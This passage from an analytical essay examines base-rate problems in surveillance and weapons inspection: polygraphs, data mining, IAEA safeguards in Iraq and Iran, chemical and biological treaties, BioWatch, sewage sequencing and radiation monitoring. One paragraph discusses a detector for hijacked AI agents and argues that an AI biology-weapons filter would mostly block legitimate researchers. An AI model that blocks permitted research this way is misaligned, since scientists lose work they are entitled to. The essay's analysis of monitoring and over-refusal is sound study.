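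The clerk's check works because it brings in a fact the machine did not have. A second check that relies on the same evidence will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. If both checks in the invented example react to technical words about toxins, and the second therefore wrongly flags 20 per cent of the innocent people who reach it instead of 1 per cent, 200,000 of them remain instead of 10,000, most of them perhaps toxicologists. The polygraph has a related problem. Doctors usually follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council found that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. The Council advised that a failed test should do no more than start a detailed investigation.

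Requiring many matches before flagging anyone can still produce many false alarms, as Pollanen shows. If there are 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of matching an innocent person, the chance that such a person matches 15 indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if any 15 of the 1,000 are enough, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents, because an innocent person matches five by chance on average and there are an enormous number of ways to match ten more. Real indicators also come in clusters (someone who works beside a chemical plant will match several), so innocent people reach the threshold more often. If an agency keeps adding data without raising the threshold, false alarms multiply. Pollanen had no operational surveillance data to test this on, since most of it is secret.

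### Materials and intentions

Base rates affect every kind of detector, but some alarms are easier to resolve than others. Plutonium gives off radiation whatever its owner intends, so an inspector who gets an alarm can measure again with a better instrument or open the container. Physical sensors can still raise false alarms for years, as has happened with BioWatch, the American network that samples city air for pathogens.

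An investigator looking at messages and purchases is usually trying to infer a purpose. A vet, a novelist and a murderer may all ask about growing anthrax in the same words. Reading the message more carefully will not always help, which is why AI companies find some biology requests ambiguous even after review. In the study of hijacked agents, when 2 per cent of runs were attacks, 11.7 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct if the harmless runs were ordinary ones, but only 3.9 per cent were correct if the harmless runs all resembled attacks. With a weapons filter for biology, the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones would come mostly from biologists, so the filter would most often disrupt legitimate and often useful research.

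### Deterrence and evasion

A system that catches hardly anyone may still be worth having if it deters people. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some security violations and prompted some confessions, and might also raise public confidence in the agencies. But these benefits depend on people believing that the test works. Presenting the findings as the committee's chair in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, Fienberg (2002) warned that the test's usefulness depends in the long run on its accuracy. Public confidence based on an inaccurate test would be undeserved, and the committee feared that misplaced faith in the test would lead officials to relax other precautions.

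Deterrence is also very hard to verify. If a monitoring system has caught nobody in ten years, it may have deterred every plotter or missed them all, or there may have been no plotters.

People whom a system does not deter will try to evade it. The National Research Council worried that serious spies had the strongest reasons to learn how to beat a polygraph. The Commission says that passenger units must notice quickly when criminals change their routes, and adjust their criteria. Evasion lowers a filter's sensitivity but does little to its false positive rate, because innocent people have no reason to disguise what they do. An old filter may therefore catch fewer guilty people but still flag as many innocent ones.

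Keeping the criteria secret slows this down but also reduces accountability. Jim Harper (2007), answering questions from the US Senate, said that secrecy made it difficult to tell which government programmes used data mining (the automated search of records for patterns), let alone whether it worked.

### Do base rates defeat mass surveillance?

The boldest version of the objection comes from Floyd Rudmin, whose argument was reproduced by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006). Rudmin wrote that because the National Security Agency's methods could never be perfect and terrorists were so rare, it was "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to find them effectively. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that perfection was a straw man, and one suggested that a system with 30,000 false positives might be useful where one with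 3 million would not be.

The readers were right about the logic. An imperfect search for a rare target fails only when the false positive rate is large compared with the base rate. Pollanen's own counterexample is DNA matching, where the chance of a coincidental match is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles will almost never produce a false match, however rare the culprit.

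A weaker objection still holds. No known method of inferring intentions from behaviour is nearly as accurate as DNA matching, and it would be hard to prove that a new one was. The Cato Institute quotes JASON, a group that advises the Pentagon, as saying that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred. A real agency could not measure a figure like the 95 per cent sensitivity in the invented example, because it would have too few known plotters to test the filter on. Jonas and Harper, in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, concluded that agencies should start from specific suspects and combine the information they already hold on them. This narrows the pool, but it will miss a plotter whom nobody yet suspects.

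Defenders of screening compare it with the alternatives. When another National Research Council report called the automated identification of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable, the computer scientist Daniel Tunkelang replied in *NRC Report* that every method yields false positives and that the important comparison was with other methods. Chatham House (2019) suggested that accurate prediction might even reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring by directing attention to the likeliest threats, but whether the predictions would be accurate is disputed.

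The best reply is that an alarm only has to trigger a cheap, harmless check. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false, but people tolerate them because the inconvenience is small and the alarms sometimes save lives. In the invented example, if the second check took ten minutes, a million checks would occupy about a hundred full-time staff for a year. A large company or a government could afford that, and 10,000 fuller investigations to find 86 people planning mass murder would probably be worth the money too.

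Whether the check is harmless depends on what it involves. Comparing a date of birth does little damage, but reading a million people's private messages is a serious intrusion even if every reader is discreet, and a call to somebody's employer could end a career. So the arithmetic does not rule out mass screening for weapons, but it does mean that authorities should presume people who have just been flagged are innocent, since nearly all of them will be.

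The public may not weigh false alarms the way the formula suggests. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults about screening travellers for criminals and terrorists. Each respondent saw an imaginary group of 200 passengers with a certain number of false alarms. On average they would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers, or 13 per cent, which would mean roughly 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU. The number of real criminals in the scenario varied from none to four, and the researchers found no evidence that it affected the answers. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and the respondents may have assumed that the false alarms would happen to somebody else.

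## International inspection of nuclear, chemical and biological activity

International inspection avoids much of the base-rate problem, because inspectors start with a list of sites and look for materials they can weigh or sample. A state accepts inspection by treaty and declares what it has, and inspectors check the declaration. The method suits nuclear material best, and no inspectorate exists for biological weapons.

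### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

By June 2020, 175 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, according to the National Academies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to have one. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb after the usual losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer would need much less.

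The IAEA also has timeliness goals, which depend on how quickly the owner could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors should detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, within three months for material in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium.

The basic check is a piece of bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

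Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. It is much harder at a plant that handles liquids and powders, where some material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief could therefore take enough for a bomb without making the accounts look wrong.

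Inspectors use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has moved or opened anything since their last visit. They call this "continuity of knowledge". Plants weigh, tag and seal cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, before shipping them to an enrichment plant, where staff weigh them again. Some instruments measure continuously with no inspector present. The National Academies found that the seal on the lid was the only check available for spent fuel in storage casks, so inspectors cannot confirm what is inside if the seal fails.

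None of this finds a plant that the state never declared. Swipe samples can help, because they may pick up dust from secret work that doesn't match what the state declared. The Additional Protocol helps more. It requires states to also declare uranium mines and research and manufacturing related to the fuel cycle, and it lets inspectors visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

### A failure in Iraq and a detection in Iran

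Before 1991, inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and found that the declared reactor fuel matched Iraq's accounts. Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not routinely check. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded fuel and make a bomb from it, but the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

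The IAEA did better in Iran, where from 2019 it reported particles of processed uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect the particles are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), while Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. The IAEA's board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" in a resolution quoted in FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington institute that takes a hard line on Iran. If the board is right, the inspectors' swipe samples picked up traces that a deliberate clean-up had missed.

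Spying contributed to this success. Israel's prime minister had publicly named one of the sites, a warehouse at Turquzabad, in 2018, after Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. The process was also very slow. The suspected programme had ended about 16 years before the first finding, and the board did not declare Iran in breach of its obligations until June 2025. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts that the board then put off reporting the breach to the UN for more than a year. It voted to do so in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

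### Iran's uranium in late 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock. By June 2026 the IAEA could not provide any information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts.

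Inspectors regained some access for a time. In November, the IAEA (2025) told its board that Iran had let them into almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. Iran cancelled the agreement behind this access the next day, after the board passed a resolution on Iran's obligations. American and Israeli attacks resumed in February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check highly enriched material like Iran's every month. By mid-November, they had not checked it for 17 months.

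Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran as saying it has no "solid guarantee" against this. There is a precedent for the worry. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military, an international case of function creep. But fear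 of attack cannot be Iran's whole reason for restricting inspections, since it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that members comply. Members declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories they have, as well as civilian plants that handle chemicals on three lists. The lists run roughly from chemicals with hardly any peaceful use to those that industry uses in bulk. Sarin is on the first list, and phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is on the third.

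In routine inspections, OPCW staff visit declared sites. They watched members destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. At civilian plants, they compare the equipment and records with the declaration and may take samples. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 of these visits a year.

A challenge inspection is much more intrusive. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands and has no right to refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can vote to stop the inspection. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demanded an inspection that found nothing would look foolish or malicious, and it might face a retaliatory demand on its own territory.

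Governments did not use this power even over Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that the Syrian government had used sarin in Khan Shaykhun that April, which meant it had either kept some back or made more.

### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

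The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it, then built what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, and allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its delegation said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed. In 2022 members agreed to set up a working group to look at verification again.

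Drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company's whole advantage may lie in a particular strain or its growing conditions, and a competitor could learn a lot from one sample or a glance at a control panel. Firms also feared that a visit would make customers suspect them. Supporters of the protocol pointed out that the American chemical industry had accepted inspections and even campaigned for the chemical weapons treaty.

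The technical objection is harder to answer. Living agents multiply, so biology has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, and the material accounting that works for plutonium is useless for them.

Even so, a limited system might have been useful. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the truth took more than a decade to establish. Investigators with a right to visit could have looked into that outbreak, even though they could not have monitored every Soviet fermenter.

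### Managed access and the warrant rule

Managed access is a set of inspection rules that let a site hide unrelated secrets while showing that it complies. During a challenge inspection, the managers of a chemical plant may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing every one, and they may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. In return, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden things have nothing to do with weapons. The Additional Protocol has similar rules for nuclear sites. (Checks on warheads need a stricter version, in which an instrument confirms that a weapon is real without revealing its design.)

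If a paint company were suspected of making chemical weapons, inspectors could swab a pipe and test the sample with an instrument programmed to report only matches with known weapons chemicals, so they would learn nothing about the paint. The weakness of such limited inspections is that a company that was cheating would hide the evidence in whatever stayed covered.

Managed access protects a site's secrets, but inspectors still need legal authority to enter private property. A treaty binds the government that ratified it, but the plant may belong to a company that did not agree to it. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires officials to ask for the owner's consent first, and the owner may refuse for any reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. To get one, they must show that the treaty covers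 the plant and that the inspectorate chose it by neutral criteria, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

The Act also has an unusually direct safeguard against function creep. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff from the federal environmental protection and workplace safety agencies may not. This prevents officials from using a weapons inspection to look for environmental or safety violations.

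These rules make inspection more legitimate at home but weaken the treaty somewhat. A challenge inspection could fail for lack of probable cause if a foreign government's suspicion rests on secret intelligence that it would never show to an American judge. That risk seems acceptable for the sake of the rule of law, and the warrant for a routine inspection is easy to get. The Act also lets the president refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, which is harder to defend. The convention gives members no such right, and any other government could copy that exception to hide a weapons plant.

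### Citizens and open-source analysts

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so some people have proposed that the public help. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the wartime atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience, called this "societal verification". He wanted states to pass laws giving every citizen the right and the duty to report breaches of a disarmament treaty to an international body.

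*A Citizen Approach to Nonproliferation*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a proposed website called Citizen Sensor. Its designers, Mark Schanfein and Steven Piet of Idaho National Laboratory, imagine a clerk who believes her trading company buys farm equipment but sees invoices for carbon-fibre tubes of the kind used in centrifuges. The website would teach her what such an order might mean and let her report it, anonymously if she wished. The designers modelled this sharing of suspicions on a "Neighborhood Watch".

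They accept that false positives are certain and want to protect the website and its contributors from the consequences, but they suggest no comparable protection for people whom contributors wrongly accuse. Public discussion of an anonymous accusation could ruin an innocent importer before anyone checked the invoices. Volunteers also have no agreed threshold for suspicion, so a foreign name on an order might be enough to make some of them suspicious.

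The fear of breeding informers comes from places like East Germany, where the secret police had well over 150,000 unofficial informers in 1989 and people learned to be careful with colleagues and friends. Reporting a shipment is different from reporting a neighbour's opinions, but a system set up for the first can come to be used for the second. A democracy could reduce this danger by accepting reports only about specified goods and activities, having them sent privately to an independent body instead of a public forum, and punishing deliberate lies. The independent body could know the informant's name but keep it secret.

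Governments already pay for information of this kind. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million and possible relocation for information on Iran's nuclear programme, including its scientists, as AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, so anyone an informer names might be in mortal danger. Iran has cited the offer among its objections to resuming inspections, so it may have made the inspectors' work harder. People who come forward also take risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

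Open-source analysts avoid most of these problems because they mainly study buildings. They use commercial satellite images, trade records and published papers, and others can repeat their work. The IAEA also buys satellite images. In February 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, and Iran refused the IAEA's request to inspect. Analysts also make mistakes. In 2011 press reports suggested that a factory at Al-Hasakah in Syria matched the plans for a centrifuge plant, but independent researchers traced its history and found that it was a cotton mill.

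### Whether inspection draws less distrust

International inspectors visit factories and laboratories, and read stock records rather than private messages. Site operators know the inspectors are there. Governments accept inspection treaties openly, often after a vote in parliament. One would therefore expect inspections to provoke less public distrust than the interception of phone calls.

Hardly anyone has tested that expectation. In 1958 the American engineer Seymour Melman published a poll of six countries in his book *Inspection for Disarmament*. Most respondents favoured a worldwide inspectorate to prevent secret bomb-making, and many said they would report violators. However, they were judging an organisation that did not exist, and people can approve of inspections without trusting the inspectors. No modern survey seems to have measured the same people's views of both treaty inspections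 and communications surveillance. Low distrust might also reflect ignorance, since the British public is unsure even of what MI6 is allowed to do and presumably knows less about the OPCW.

Iraq is evidence that inspectors have sometimes deserved more trust than they received. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his staff had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme there. The United States and Britain cited secret intelligence to the contrary and invaded that month. Their own investigators later found that the inspectors had been right.

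Most of the distrust on record comes from those who face inspection, such as the Iranian government and the drug companies that lobbied against the biological protocol. The public may be calm about inspection only because inspectors examine other people. If so, that calm does not reliably predict how people will react when monitoring covers their own DNA orders or their conversations with an AI model.

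## Radiation and pathogen sensors in cities

Sensors in cities check the air, sewage or background radiation in public places for traces of a weapon. Most record nothing about individuals, but one American programme drew angry protests because officials had pointed the detectors mainly at mosques and at the homes and businesses of Muslims.

### BioWatch

President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in January 2003, a little over a year after the anthrax letters, and the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air collectors running in 20 American cities within 80 days. The system was meant to detect a germ attack before anyone fell ill. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how it works. A pump draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. Taking the filter to a public health laboratory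 can take another four hours, and testing it can take up to eight more. A result may therefore come 36 hours after the germ reached the filter.

The laboratory runs one test for each of five dangerous agents, using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more that target other parts of the same agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result", and a committee of local health officials and emergency services decides what to do.

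Laboratories declared 149 of these results between 2003 and 2014, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most were for the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infection, but the tests had reacted to a harmless relative that lives in the environment. Scientists had no reason to look for such relatives before BioWatch. If 600 collectors had run every day for those 12 years, there would have been about one false alarm for every 18,000 filters. Even at this low rate, every alarm was false because there were no attacks to detect.

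One of these alarms came in September 2005, when collectors around the National Mall in Washington picked up traces of the tularaemia bacterium on a weekend when large crowds had gathered, some for an anti-war march. The city's health officials learned of it days later. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but if someone had released the bacterium deliberately, the delay would have used up much of the time that early detection was supposed to save.

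DHS introduced stricter tests for BioWatch in 2011 and 2012, and there were no more alarms through the end of 2014. One of the changes reduced the number of times a laboratory copies the DNA before calling a sample negative, which also makes it easier to miss a real pathogen. Officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But they had never worked out how well the equipment would have to perform to do so, and nobody can test it by releasing live anthrax in a city. GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information about what the system could detect.

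Attempts to replace the system have failed. DHS wanted a "lab-in-a-box" that would test the air every four to six hours and report the results automatically, but it cancelled the project in April 2014 after problems in testing and an analysis suggesting that the benefits did not justify the cost. DHS then planned to combine sensors with software that detects anomalies. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce a signal similar to that of a germ, and that nobody had used such software to detect germs in a city.

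In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that BioWatch had never been significantly updated and that attempts to modernise it had been cancelled for lack of money. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, quotes this but rejects the newspaper's conclusion that the United States is vulnerable, because air detectors are only a small part of the country's preparations. He also suggests that the system has survived because nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a project that might one day detect an attack.

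Congress broke up the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction in its 2026 budget and gave FEMA, the disaster relief agency, $84 million for the biological programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). The White House wants to move the office's work again in 2027, to CISA, the cybersecurity agency. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* notes that BioWatch would keep its funding under the proposal.

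Workers still collect BioWatch filters by hand every day. The program has more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, where roughly a third of Americans live, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026). Even local agencies applying for money to run the samplers must sign a nondisclosure agreement before DHS will tell them the locations. DHS is also testing newer equipment. *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that test boxes in the New York subway typically hold about 16 detection technologies, and that Austin, Miami and Seattle may be next.

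BioWatch intrudes very little on the public's privacy, because the laboratories test the filters only for germs. People in these cities rely on the system, but in 2015 its own operators could not show that it would work, which raises doubts about competence.

### Sequencing sewage and travellers' samples

BioWatch laboratories can find only the pathogens they test for. Sequencing, which reads the genetic material in a sample, can in principle reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Many pathogens leave traces in the faeces of people they infect, so a sample from a sewage works contains traces from everyone the works serves. A laboratory can test that sample for one disease by PCR, or it can sequence everything in it and use software to compare the sequences with those of known pathogens. Analysts can search for an unknown pathogen by looking for a sequence that makes up a growing share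 of the samples from week to week, or for stretches of DNA joined in a way that doesn't occur in nature.

Nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless sources such as gut bacteria, which makes a new pathogen hard to detect. If one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to find about ten from the virus. Pathogens also show up in sewage only after people have caught the disease. Testing sewage can therefore reveal an epidemic that is starting to spread, but it is much less useful against anthrax, which hardly ever passes from person to person.

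The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has sampled travellers since 2021. Passengers arriving at certain airports can volunteer a nasal swab anonymously. A laboratory mixes swabs from several people, tests the mixture and sequences it if it is positive. In the winter of 2021–22 the programme found a new form of the Omicron variant of covid about six weeks before anyone else reported it in North America. The programme also samples waste from aircraft toilets without asking passengers' permission.

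Mixing many people's sewage protects their privacy because a positive result from a city of 100,000 shows only that somebody there is infected. The protection weakens as the number of people falls. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the covid virus in the sewage from one student residence, tested all 311 residents, and found two who were infected but had no symptoms. That probably prevented an outbreak, but it also shows how quickly a mixed sample can lead to named individuals. Aircraft sewage could lead to individuals in the same way, since an aircraft carries a similar number of people and the airline has a list of them.

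Sewage also contains human DNA and traces of drugs. A laboratory that sequences everything in a sample can delete the human sequences, but the public has to trust it to do so. Police in China have used sewage tests to help track down a drug maker, and a democratic government might be tempted to do the same. A law could prevent most such misuse by setting a minimum number of people per sample and barring the police from the results.

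Finding unknown weapons this way was still at the research stage in late 2026. In November, DHS chose eight finalists in a competition for software that can detect known and unknown threats in environmental sequencing data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). DHS wants this software because someone may in future use a computer to design a germ that matches nothing in the reference libraries. The prize money is nearly $1 million, a little over 1 per cent of what Congress gave FEMA for the biological programme that year.

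### Radiation checks at Muslim sites

In December 2005 *U.S. News & World Report* revealed that the FBI and a nuclear emergency team from the Department of Energy had been secretly measuring radiation at more than 100 Muslim sites in and around Washington, in search of a terrorist nuclear bomb. The sites included mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses. The programme began in early 2002. At its peak, three vehicles checked 120 sites a day around Washington, nearly all of them Muslim sites on a list that the FBI drew up. The teams made daily checks there for about ten months and resumed them at times of high threat. They also checked similar places in Chicago, Detroit, Las Vegas, New York and Seattle when the threat level rose.

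Nobody sought a warrant for the monitoring. The magazine's sources said that investigators often went onto the property they were checking, and that people who questioned its legality were threatened with losing their jobs. An FBI official confirmed the magazine's account, according to JURIST's *FBI confirms radiation monitoring of Muslim mosques, businesses, homes*. Another official, speaking anonymously, understood that the programme had been stopped or greatly reduced, perhaps as early as that spring.

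WWRN's *U.S. Monitored Muslim Sites Across Nation for Radiation*, a news report from the time, gives the government's defence. A Justice Department spokesman said that the FBI did not target anyone by ethnicity or religion and went where its intelligence led. Another said that al-Qaeda was trying to get radioactive material to attack Americans, and that the teams had only taken passive readings from areas open to the public. The government counted car parks and the driveways leading to private buildings as such areas.

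Fear of an attack was reasonable in 2002, and a detector in a passing van is much less intrusive than a phone tap. But the Justice Department said that the FBI acted "only on specific information about a potential attack", which is hard to believe when it was checking 120 sites a day. The FBI seems to have chosen the sites largely by religion. Ten months at that rate would be about 36,000 checks, and officials did not announce finding a weapon in any of them.

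Muslim organisations objected mainly to this. Ibrahim Hooper of the Council on American-Islamic Relations said the message was that "being Muslim is sufficient evidence to warrant scrutiny". Johari Abdul-Malik, an imam in Virginia, complained that the government was spying on people at worship and that no judge had reviewed it. Mukit Hossain, a trustee of another Virginia mosque, said the checks harassed people without finding any terrorists and would feed anti-Muslim feeling.

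The American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee formally requested the addresses of all the sites checked around Washington, to verify officials' assurance that they had not chosen people by religion or origin (ADC 2005). The request reflects the views of community leaders, and no one seems to have polled ordinary American Muslims on whether the checks changed their trust in the FBI.

### Whether a radiation check is a search

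The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the legal dispute was about whether measuring radiation from outside a building is a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police needed a warrant to aim a heat sensor at the home of a suspected marijuana grower. The ruling applies when officials use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a private home that they could otherwise have learned only by going inside.

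Orin Kerr's *FBI Radiation Surveillance Program* (2005), a law professor's blog post written as the story broke, discusses how far *Kyllo* applies to radiation detection. Measuring gamma rays in the surrounding air may differ from measuring the heat of a particular wall. Geiger counters may qualify as technology in general public use, since anybody can buy one. *Kyllo* also concerned a home, so it may not protect a mosque or a warehouse.

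How much a sensor reveals should matter too. A heat sensor like the one in *Kyllo* can show when somebody is having a bath, but a radiation detector reveals very little about most households. In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *Illinois v. Caballes* that letting a trained dog sniff a stopped car for drugs is not a search, because the dog reveals only something that nobody has a right to possess. Vans with X-ray scanners that show the contents of nearby vehicles are much more like the heat sensor. *Is the Whole Country an Airport Security Zone?* (2010) reports that one company had sold more than 500 of these vans.

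Some lawyers argued that even if the radiation checks were searches, they were reasonable because a nuclear bomb is far more dangerous than a marijuana plant. But the Court has refused to relax the warrant rule for other grave crimes, including murder.

No court seems to have ruled on the checks themselves. The government's case is fairly strong for readings taken from the street, but much weaker for those taken on driveways. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a porch, because they had entered private property to gather evidence.

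### Patients who set off alarms

Unlike drug dogs, radiation detectors often react to legal sources of radiation. Doctors use radioactive substances for heart and bone scans and to treat thyroid disease. After a large dose of radioactive iodine, a patient can set off a sensitive detector for about three months.

In *A License for Geiger Counters?* (2008), a former patient who commuted through New York's Penn Station imagines a police officer stopping him when the radiation detector on the officer's belt goes off. The patient would not want to reach suddenly for his wallet. The officer could not simply trust a hospital letter, or even the phone number printed on it, so he ought to look up the number himself. He would then somehow have to prove his identity to the hospital staff before they could discuss a patient.

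A spectrometer solves part of this problem. It measures the energy of gamma rays as well as counting them, so it can tell medical iodine from plutonium. The officer can then let the patient go without a phone call, but he has still learned that a stranger has probably been treated for thyroid disease. The intrusion would be small if he kept no record, and larger if a network of detectors stored the reading with the time and place.

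### Volunteers with detectors

Jonathan Fischbach, a US government lawyer, proposed such a network in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2018, though his would consist of volunteers. His main evidence that it would work is a test at Purdue University in Indiana on 21 July 2007. A man carried radioactive cobalt-60 onto the campus in a backpack and hid it in a car park. Fifteen minutes later, the state transport department was told that nuclear material was on the campus, and sent out a team with radiation sensors attached to their phones. A server compared their readings with the normal level for each spot and showed the differences on a map. The team noticed high readings within five minutes and found the backpack two minutes later.

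The account comes from an interview with Ephraim Fischbach, a Purdue physicist who helped to develop the system. The searchers also knew that there was a source to find and roughly where it was. The test therefore shows that people with networked phones can quickly locate a strong source after a tip-off, but not that volunteers going about their day would notice one that nobody suspected.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, came closer to testing this with its SIGMA programme. The agency tried 100 networked detectors and then, in about 2016, around 1,000. Volunteers carried many of these, each small enough to fit in a bag, through Washington. By 2018 government agencies were starting to use the system.

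Under Jonathan Fischbach's proposal, phones would report only their location and a radiation reading, and anyone could leave the network at any time. He thinks people might join out of patriotism, or to find out how much radiation they had received in an attack. He adds that the government could use volunteers' readings to follow a suspect when it lacked the evidence for a warrant. He denies that this would be a way around the Fourth Amendment, because the volunteers would have given the data freely. However, the suspect would not have agreed to any of this.

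### A detector in every phone

Longman and the Purdue physicist Ephraim Fischbach (2026), in *What if the smartphone in your pocket was also a radiation detector?*, argue that a volunteer network of a few thousand would be useless. The radiation from smuggled material is faint, so several detectors have to pass within a few metres of it. They think the method starts to work with tens of millions of detectors, and would like a spectrometer in every smartphone ("just give us your 8.3 billion phones"). They put the cost at a few dollars each. At $3 each, 8.3 billion spectrometers would cost about $25 billion.

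They concede that many kinds of hidden bomb would still get past the sensors. Thick lead blocks the radiation, but it is heavy, and they expect terrorists to make mistakes when using it. The risk of being caught might also deter some terrorists.

Longman and Fischbach say the data would be anonymous, but that is not enough to protect civil liberties, because a phone that reports its position all day can be identified from its movements. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Having phones report only unusual readings could reduce this risk, but Longman and Fischbach want constant reports to learn the normal level everywhere.

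If the plan led everyone to carry a radiation detector, the device would clearly be in general public use, and *Kyllo* might no longer require police to get a warrant before pointing one at a house.

### Four factors in public acceptance

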